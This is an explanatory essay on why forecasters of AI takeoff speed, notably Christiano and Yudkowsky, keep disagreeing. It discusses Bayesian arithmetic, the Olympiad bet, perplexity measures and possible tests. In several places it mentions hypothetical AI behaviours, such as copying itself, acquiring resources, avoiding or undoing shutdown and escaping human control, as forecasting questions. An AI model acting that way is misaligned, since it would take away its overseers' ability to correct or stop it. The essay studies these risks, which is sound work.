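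Christiano pointed to birds, which are clever although their brains are small and use little energy. He argued that evolution could have given many animals small, clever brains but mostly hadn't, so Yudkowsky could not assume that evolution takes every such opportunity. Christiano called this a reductio of Yudkowsky's position, meaning that it showed the position led to absurdity. Yudkowsky replied, "and here I had thought it was a reductio of your position".

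After many more messages, the two sides discovered they had been answering different questions. Cotra and Christiano were discussing what had changed between chimpanzees and humans, while Yudkowsky was mainly explaining why the human line had taken off and the elephant and dinosaur lines had not. He thought better brain algorithms must have evolved at some point after the dinosaurs, but his argument did not require most of them to be recent.

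Christiano said he could accept one recent change as important as the step from older neural networks to the transformer, if there had been about ten like it earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent changes and 243 earlier ones. Christiano at first accepted that too, and Yudkowsky said he was again confused about where they disagreed.

### The disagreement they did find

Cotra did more than Christiano or Yudkowsky to locate the real difference between them. Christiano proposed asking how long any given AI would take to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but he was not sure the gap between their arrivals would be more than two years.

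Christiano's guess implies that an AI that takes two years to improve itself would come about 13 years before one that takes two hours. Two years is 17,520 hours, and reducing that to two hours takes about 13 halvings, at one per year. The slower AI would have finished improving itself more than a decade before anyone could build the faster one. Yudkowsky's view is that both might become possible within months of each other, in which case the slower one would give little warning.

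Cotra explained that the AI of 2021 could not have improved itself to superintelligence in any amount of time, so the question was how long the first AI that could do it would take. Yudkowsky expected it to take a fairly short time. Christiano expected it to take a long time, with later AIs taking steadily less, and he agreed that this difference was probably the main disagreement.

The two sides still had nothing to measure, because both agreed that GPT-3 would not improve itself however long it ran. Christiano thought somebody could build a very slow self-improving AI with a great deal of engineering, but that nobody would bother because it would be useless. So there may be no measurements of self-improvement until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

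### Kulveit's explanation

Kulveit wrote *Continuity Assumptions* in the year after these conversations, partly to explain why they had achieved so little. He guesses that people's intuitions about continuity come from how they do mathematics, and compares them to a neural network trained on a lifetime of technical reasoning. One new fact hardly changes such a network, and a clever person can usually reinterpret the fact to fit. He also notices that people who expect a jump in one quantity, such as AI's generality, tend to expect jumps in others, such as its ability to deceive, although neither expectation requires the other.

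In the transcripts, Christiano revised an estimate about Go but kept his general view of AI progress. He first put DeepMind's best Go program five or six years ahead of the trend, then worked through the published ratings. The program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best one of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so it had made some 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead, which AI Impacts would call a substantial jump. He kept his general view because so few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did.

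Kulveit offers no data for his explanation. As evidence that discussion changes little, he compares Christiano's 2018 essay with the 2021 debate and says that Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent years in discussion. A commenter objected that they may not have discussed takeoff between those dates. Another difficulty is that Yudkowsky often reasons with continuous quantities. For example, his comparison with a nuclear pile depends on a multiplication factor that rises smoothly past 1.

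People also change their minds more than Kulveit's account suggests. Katja Grace came to think large jumps were more common after her group had counted them, though it took a long investigation, rather than a single fact, to change her view. Christiano's reaction to the Go figures can be explained without assuming an unusual habit of mind. If he already expected jumps in neglected fields, a jump in Go was only weak evidence against his view.

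### Structured attempts

The most careful way to get two camps to argue is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one on whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not whether progress would be continuous, so it is only indirect evidence about the takeoff dispute.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, spent about two months reading, discussing and forecasting. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

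The groups remained further apart than they look in percentages. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To move from 0.12% to 20%, the sceptic would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, equivalent to nearly eight independent observations that each double the odds.

The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried another way of finding informative questions.)

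This result is not unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars in various fields said after such projects. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group felt they had learned when each theory held, which is useful even if nobody abandons a theory.

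Other projects map the disagreement without trying to end it. In 2021 David Manheim, Daniel Eth and others built a graphical model of takeoff, a diagram of which beliefs depend on which. They divided the question into whether AI progress would feed on itself, whether there would be a jump around human-level AI even without such feedback, how fast the economy would grow afterwards, and whether many systems or only a few would hold the most power. The diagram makes it easier to see that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect powerful feedback and disagree more about a jump. But forecasting with such a model requires probabilities, and people disagree about those.

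In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They found 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. In 76% of cases, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated.

When 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk were paired with 106 pessimistic ones, 82% of the 9,182 pairs from different speakers contradicted each other. For arguments about jobs, the figure was 37%. The two sides differed mostly over forecasts and causes, and rarely over current facts. For instance, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of AI and agreed that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would become powerful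 and whether people could recover from a failure. Someone who expects gradual progress has more reason to expect small failures first, so whether progress will be gradual or sudden is part of their disagreement.

The study covers only the reasons that one podcast's guests gave aloud. Its 9,182 comparisons reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they are much weaker evidence than 9,182 independent comparisons would be. But it found a disagreement mainly about forecasts and causes, as the FRI study did, even though the FRI participants had months to argue and the podcast guests did not need to meet each other.

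The 2025 joint article by members of the *AI 2027* group and the "normal technology" camp recorded what the two sides agreed on. Besides their shared views on strong AGI, they agreed that AI would probably soon master most existing benchmarks while still failing at some mundane tasks, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Policymakers could act on the shared recommendations without waiting for the dispute to end. But nobody could use a year of broken benchmark records to decide which camp was right, because both had predicted them.

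### The arithmetic of weak evidence

Observations that both sides expect move opinion very slowly. Suppose that AI progress has a 95% chance of staying smooth over some period on the continuity view and a 90% chance on the discontinuity view. If it does stay smooth, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

A neutral observer who began at 50% should move to 51% in favour of the continuity view. After $n$ independent observations of this kind, the probability is

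$$\frac{1.056^{\,n}}{1 + 1.056^{\,n}}$$

Ten smooth observations would bring the observer to 63% confidence in the gradual view, and it would take 55 to reach 95%. A break in the trend would count for more, because it had a 10% chance on the discontinuity view and 5% on the gradual view. One break would therefore double the odds in favour of discontinuity, enough to cancel about 13 smooth observations. So Yudkowsky can reasonably give more weight to a few surprises than to a long list of trends that held, provided he counts the surprises fairly.

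However, successive points on one trend are not independent. If a trend holds all year because companies settled their spending in January, ten readings from that year will tend to be smooth together. If they were certain to be all smooth or all broken, ten readings would provide no more evidence than one, and the observer would still be at 51%. This is why a graph with many points can seem like overwhelming evidence to someone who already expects continuity but leave someone else unconvinced.

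Two people who accept the same likelihood ratios can also still disagree widely if their initial probabilities were far apart. Evidence that doubles the odds of the discontinuity view raises one person's probability for that view from 10% to 18% and another's from 90% to 95%.

People could also treat each other's opinions as evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same prior probabilities, each knows the other's conclusion, and each knows that the other is rational and knows the same about them. But people often start with different priors. During the argument about brains, Yudkowsky said he could explain Christiano's position only by a very strange prior that he did not understand.

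### How the same evidence can push people apart

The same evidence should sometimes move rational people's beliefs in opposite directions. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp explained when this can happen. If two people agree on how probable an observation is under each hypothesis, it has to move their beliefs in the same direction. But if its probability also depends on something else they disagree about, one can rationally become more confident in a hypothesis while the other becomes less confident.

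Suppose two people are unsure whether general reasoning depends on one core ability or on many separate skills, and whether developers can prepare a model specially for a test of unfamiliar problems. They agree on the following chances of a sudden jump in scores on that test.

| | One core ability | Many separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Special preparation does not help | 40% | 10% |
| Special preparation helps | 20% | 40% |

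The bottom row reflects the idea that if reasoning is a collection of skills, a company can jump ahead on one test by training the right ones. Such training will achieve less if reasoning depends on a core ability that the model lacks.

Anna gives the core-ability theory a 60% chance and is 90% sure that special preparation doesn't help. She puts the probability of a jump at 38% if there is a core ability and 13% if there isn't, so when a jump happens, her confidence in the theory rises to 81%. Ben gives the theory a 40% chance and is 90% sure that preparation does help. He puts the probability of a jump at 22% if there is a core ability and 37% if there isn't, so the same jump lowers his confidence to 28%. Neither has made a mistake, and more jumps of the same kind could push them further apart for a while.

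Much of the disagreement over GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 has this form. Anna and Ben would learn more by finding out whether OpenAI had trained the model for the test's kind of game than by seeing it retested.

Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions the theory predicted. This means we cannot infer bias just because two people drew opposite conclusions from one result, though it doesn't show that AI forecasters revise their beliefs in the same way.

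### Selective reading, group loyalty and vague claims

Selective reading does not seem to explain the disagreement. If each side read only what suited it, the two sides should know different facts, but Koçak and colleagues rarely found disputes over current facts, and Yudkowsky and Christiano knew most of the same examples. The FRI participants also had to engage with each other's arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that they still disagreed because they misunderstood each other.

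Selection more plausibly affects how people use the facts they share. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs go looking for industries that have them, but Christiano said that researchers had looked at every example they could find. Even with Moravec's words in front of them, the two disagreed about what he had predicted in 1988. Moravec had forecast that a supercomputer would be powerful enough to match a human mind before 2010, and that a $1,000 computer would be by 2030. Yudkowsky took the first date as the real forecast of human-level AI and counted it as a failure, while Christiano took the second, which could still turn out to be quite good.

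Group loyalty is harder to rule out. In the FRI study, the two camps came almost entirely from different professions, so a difference in loyalty would look much like a difference in expertise. But loyalty explains the 2021 debate poorly, since Yudkowsky and Christiano had worked on the same problem for years and both feared that advanced AI would escape human control. Christiano said this fear was almost unrelated to his view of takeoff speed. Pride may have mattered more. They spent much of the second conversation on who deserved credit for earlier predictions, which made it harder for either to concede a point.

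The transcripts best support the third explanation, that the claims were too vague. When one man asked the other what would count as "twice as good at AI research" or a "large innovation", both phrases turned out to be unclear. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's questions had this problem. One criterion required copies of an AI to restart each other after a shutdown. A reader of the institute's summary could not tell whether this meant a modest technical feat or something closer to breaking into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder.

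But greater precision would not have ended the disagreement. The FRI participants gave exact probabilities for the same catastrophe by the same date, and still differed by a factor of more than 150. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. The two groups disagreed much more about how soon AI would cause a disaster, and what kind, than about whether it would ever do serious harm.

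## Observations that could change minds

A good test of the two views is an observation to which their supporters assign clearly different probabilities in advance. The result has to be clear enough for the side that predicted wrongly to accept, and it has to arrive early enough to inform decisions. The test should also bear on a crux of the disagreement. Many proposed tests don't, because they show only how fast AI is improving, and both views allow for very fast progress.

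A doubling of world output within four years, Christiano's criterion, would be clear evidence on a question central to the disagreement, but it might not come for decades. A record score on a new benchmark comes quickly, but people then argue about what the benchmark measures. In their best-known bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky assigned different probabilities to an outcome that would be fairly clear and known early, but it was less relevant to their central disagreement.

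### The Olympiad bet

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) sets out forecasts that he and Yudkowsky had made the previous November about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal at it under the contest's time limits. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, since that would make a loss more informative, and later treated his forecast as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

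In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

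which moves a neutral observer from 50% to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the observer would have moved only to 52%.

Christiano had written beforehand that if AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. He added that he would raise it somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

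Even this bet had ambiguous terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the contest, so if a company had first reached gold level in November 2025, both men could have claimed to be right. On a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders also argued over whether a newer model solving the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano wrote that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

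### Did it test continuity?

Before the result, Christiano thought it would have little bearing on whether progress is continuous. He expects smooth progress in crowded and valuable fields, but few people had invested in theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. This seems inconsistent with his plan to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won a gold medal. He explained that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI more than gradual scaling does.

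AI's path to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad looks rather gradual. Google's AlphaProof system solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal. Months before the 2025 contest, traders already put the chance of an AI winning gold at around 80%.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the winning models showed better reliability and no clear new ability. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the five problems they solved at 25 or less in difficulty, while AlphaProof had solved a 40 the year before. He rated the sixth at 50, which he has given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. Neither model found even the right answer to it. The contest usually has two hard problems, so the models might have missed gold in a normal year.

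Christiano was therefore wrong mainly about the date. Suppose an AI gold medal by 2025 had a 30% chance if AI improved quickly at mathematics and a 5% chance if it improved slowly, whether or not progress came in jumps. Someone who thinks speed and continuity are unrelated should then learn nothing about continuity from the medal. Someone else might give fast progress in mathematics a 50% chance if the discontinuity view is right and a 25% chance if the continuity view is right. The medal then has a probability of 17.5% on the first view and 11.25% on the second, so it favors discontinuity by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2 for learning directly that progress was fast. If that person already knew progress was fast, the medal would favor neither view.

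Yudkowsky's 16% was also not a distinctive forecast of sudden progress. One commenter in 2022 thought most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability, and an early trader's bets lowered the market's probability from 58% to 40%. By the same arithmetic, someone who had said 40% deserves two and a half times as much credit as Yudkowsky, regardless of their view on takeoff. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy and said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

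After AlphaProof's silver medal, Yudkowsky and Christiano could have better tested their disagreement by forecasting the size of the next step, measured by the hardest problem that any AI would solve in 2025. A leap in difficulty rating from 40 to 50 would have supported Yudkowsky. No such leap happened, which slightly supports Christiano, although Epoch AI notes that failing on so hard a problem rules out only extremely rapid progress.

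### Ranking questions with conditional trees

Christiano and Yudkowsky found their question by trial and error. The Forecasting Research Institute has a more systematic method, the conditional tree. An expert starts from an ultimate question and names earlier events that would change their answer. The tree records how likely each event is, and how likely the ultimate outcome is if the event happens and if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues tried the method with 21 AI experts between May 2022 and October 2023. Their ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

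They rank the questions by value of information, which depends on how far an answer would move a forecast and on how likely each answer is. In a simple version, with $U$ for the ultimate outcome and $Q$ for the earlier event, the average movement is

$$P(Q)\,\bigl|P(U \mid Q) - P(U)\bigr| + P(\text{not } Q)\,\bigl|P(U \mid \text{not } Q) - P(U)\bigr|$$

For an observer at even odds between two views that give the event probabilities $p$ and $q$, this reduces to

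$$\frac{|p - q|}{2}$$

The Olympiad bet, with forecasts of 16% and 8%, had an average movement of only 4 percentage points. Forecasts of 60% and 20% would give an average movement of 20 points. A dramatic event can have a very small average movement because it will almost certainly not happen. If one view gives it a 2% chance and the other 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 20, but the average movement is about one point.

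Eight superforecasters then judged the questions. McCaslin and colleagues report that the questions from the trees that would have answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. According to *Conditional on the following events*, the experts' questions included whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years from 2023 to 2030, and whether somebody would shut down an AI by 2050 because it sought power. The panel was small, and a question that is informative about extinction may be useless for takeoff, because revenue, for example, could double on schedule before either a smooth takeoff or a sudden one.

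Applying the method to takeoff would also raise a problem that the Forecasting Research Institute met in its adversarial collaboration, where the questions that would most inform each camp were largely different. The institute found that the concerned group ranked questions about alignment highest, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities and were rarely moved by theory. A likely reason, given in *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, is that people who disagree often divide the problem differently. Christiano's tree would probably branch on whether weak AI is profitable, and Yudkowsky's on whether a small change can open up many abilities, so a useful shared question has to matter on both trees.

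### What AI companies could report

Some of the observations most likely to change minds concern AI's part in its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* appeared in September 2026, with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among its authors, both writing in a personal capacity. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the paper calls on AI companies to report the share of research that AI has automated, the pace of progress, how they divide research spending, and how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

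The share of automated research is of little use alone, because both views expect it to rise. Suppose AI does a share $s$ of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research can then speed up by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - s}$$

| Share automated | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The first row uses the share that Anthropic reported for August 2026, up from 1% in March. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is higher than 1.35, perhaps because AI also helps with the work that people still lead. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points to the share but raises the limit tenfold. A smooth rise in automation could therefore produce a very steep rise in the pace of research, although anyone who knew the formula would expect it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions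 about long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. According to this formula, that threshold would come fairly early in the acceleration.

According to the September paper, three things could prevent an explosion: limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns to research. The indicators could help tell these apart. If the automated share stalled at 80%, the remaining tasks would be the obstacle. If the share kept rising but progress did not speed up, the cause would more likely be hardware or diminishing returns, and the division of spending could help show which. A company short of chips for experiments would be expected to spend any extra money on chips rather than on more AI researchers.

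Companies would need to use the same measure. Anthropic's 26% refers to work where people supervise only the general direction. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The two measures aren't comparable, and either company could produce an apparent jump by changing its definition.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure that would not depend on who does the research. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he asks developers to publish the perplexity of their base models. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but has not yet had the later training that turns it into a product. The logarithm of perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in studies of algorithmic progress, here measured on text the model has not seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually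 comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. The last column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
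| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

In 2021, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress could be. Perplexity is a serious candidate, but it did not reassure him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes his reply that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki agrees that this was not at all clear beforehand. He recalls that solutions to long-standing problems began to arrive one after another once OpenAI upgraded to the model that scored 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could see a similarly sudden change as soon as 2027.

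Perplexity can also miss a lot of progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The products improved a great deal in that time, mainly because OpenAI trained the models to reason at length, which does not lower perplexity. Perplexity then fell steeply in 2026. Someone who watched only this measure would have seen almost no progress and then a sudden improvement, while the Epoch Capabilities Index climbed fairly steadily.

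OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may result from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

Nobody knows how low the error score can go. If the floor is 0.6, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.2, the same drop removes 11%. Forecasters who assume different floors could therefore disagree about whether the drop is a leap or routine progress.

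Comparing scores across companies is possible but awkward. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft splits text into tokens the way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data, which comes from OpenAI's internal code. Other developers would need a common set of texts. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

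Pachocki's forecast of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 is too vague to test, since almost any new ability would satisfy it. The two sides could make it testable by listing, say, 20 tasks that current models fail and estimating the probability that models will master each one within that range. If trends give warning, people who extend them should be good at predicting which tasks models will master. If nobody can do better than guesswork, that would support Yudkowsky, even if the curve for perplexity itself is perfectly smooth. The test would not cover Byrnes's scenario, in which the decisive system does not learn mainly from a large body of text.

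### A set of tests

The table below lists other observations that could change people's minds. "Stated" marks an expectation that someone on that side has expressed, and "Inferred" marks one that seems to follow from the side's arguments.

| Observation | Crux | Continuity view | Discontinuity view | When people would know | How they could explain it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new method overtakes the best systems with little computing power | Whether a simple, far better way of learning exists | A less efficient version on a large cluster comes more than a year earlier (stated by Greenblatt) | One gaming card is enough to train it (stated by Byrnes) | At any time; Byrnes guesses in 5 to 25 years | It learned from the output of larger models, or had an obscure forerunner |
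| One advance supplies most of the gains in a period | Lumpiness | Many small improvements supply most of them (stated by Hanson) | A single insight can supply most of them (inferred) | Years later, after experiments that remove one change at a time | It needed many supporting changes, or the baseline was weak |
| Speed of research when AI does all of it with fixed computing power | Returns to research effort | It continues the rise seen under partial automation (inferred) | It leaps when AI no longer needs people (inferred) | Near full automation, though small trials could begin earlier | The trial was too small, or the AI used up a backlog of easy ideas |
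| The gap between leading developers | Whether improvements spread | Rivals stay fairly close (stated by Hanson) | One project pulls far ahead (stated by Yudkowsky) | Every few months, if developers publish comparable scores | Some companies hide their best models, or one spends far more |
| Growth of world output before AGI | Whether weaker AI is useful enough to change the economy | Output first doubles within four years (stated by Christiano) | Growth stays near 5% a year (stated by Yudkowsky) | Months or years afterwards, from official statistics | Regulation and slow adoption kept useful AI out of the economy |

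A method that used little compute and beat every existing system would be the most striking result, but it is a poor test for the next few years. Even Byrnes would probably not consider it likely by 2028, so its absence by then will change almost nobody's mind. If such a method did appear, people would have to check that it had not learned from the output of a much larger model.

The share of gains that came from a single advance directly measures how lumpy progress is, but it takes a long time to establish. Researchers still disagreed about the transformer's share eight years after Google published it. AI companies could shorten the delay by repeating old training runs with one change removed and choosing the baseline before seeing the results.

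A company that had fully automated its research could give its AI researchers a fixed set of chips and record how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If the first three doublings took 3, 2.4 and 1.9 months, progress would be speeding itself up. That alone would not favour either view, because Christiano expects such feedback too. Comparing different degrees of automation would be informative. The continuity view would gain support if people could predict the result with 100% of the work automated from the results with 80% and 90%, and lose support if that result came as a surprise.

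The gap between developers is the easiest of these to watch. A simple measure is how long ago the leader passed its nearest rival's current score. But the gap bears more on Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky than on Christiano's, because one company can pull far ahead without any break in the trend.

Output statistics may respond too slowly to be useful, so Cotra's measure of progress in physical technology could replace them. On the "slow" view she describes on Planned Obsolescence, AI cannot improve itself explosively until machines also automate the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Progress in fields like batteries and robotics should then speed up visibly before AI can do all of scientists' thinking. On the "fast" view, software improves itself to far beyond human level within months while physical technology hardly changes, and centuries' worth of inventions follow soon afterwards.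 Little change in physical technology before AI can do all of scientists' thinking would therefore support the fast view, and that evidence could arrive early.

### When the evidence comes too late

Yudkowsky expects the clearest evidence for his view to arrive too late for anyone to use. Christiano reports that he and Yudkowsky looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions too, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". When they discussed a bet on world output, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that a bet that paid out only right before the end would be unsatisfying.

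It would be wrong to dismiss a view because its best evidence comes late, since the world may work that way, but the delay is not a reason to believe the view either.

The difficulty is also less symmetrical than it looks. Christiano predicts things that should happen before AGI, so if they don't happen, that can count against him before AGI arrives. Suppose AI comes to do nearly all AI research while the world economy still grows at its usual rate. If this has a 30% chance on the continuity view and a 90% chance on the discontinuity view, seeing it should raise a neutral observer's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 75%, without anyone having to wait for a catastrophe.

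Even if AI progress is gradual, people may get evidence of danger too late or be unable to act on it. In November 2026 Christiano said that methods of risk assessment are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He added that security at the leading companies is too weak for them to slow down safely, because others could steal the systems they were holding back.

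A current disagreement between two forecasters has a similar weakness. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a debate on 27 November 2026 in which Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gave about 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50%, the answer would move a neutral observer by 15 points on average, nearly four times as much as the Olympiad bet. Yet a yes would come only once the explosion had happened, and the question is mostly about dates. Erdil also predicts that by next year AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those results will be clear and early, but they would hardly surprise Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027.

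Decision-makers can't always wait for a good test. If a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the best available test gives three months' warning, work has to start nine months before the result for the safeguard to be ready in time. That decision depends on costs as well as probabilities. A safeguard that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 is worth building if the chance of needing it is above 5%, so two people who put that chance at 30% and 50% should both build it.

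Sarma and colleagues give similar advice to governments. They compare AGI to military contingencies, which planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. Pachocki's proposal goes further, because developers would commit to stopping at an agreed perplexity until they could monitor AI better. He has not yet suggested a first limit or a date. Such a limit could give people time to study an intermediate system whichever view is right, unless the dangerous ability arrives before the limit or through a method that perplexity doesn't measure.
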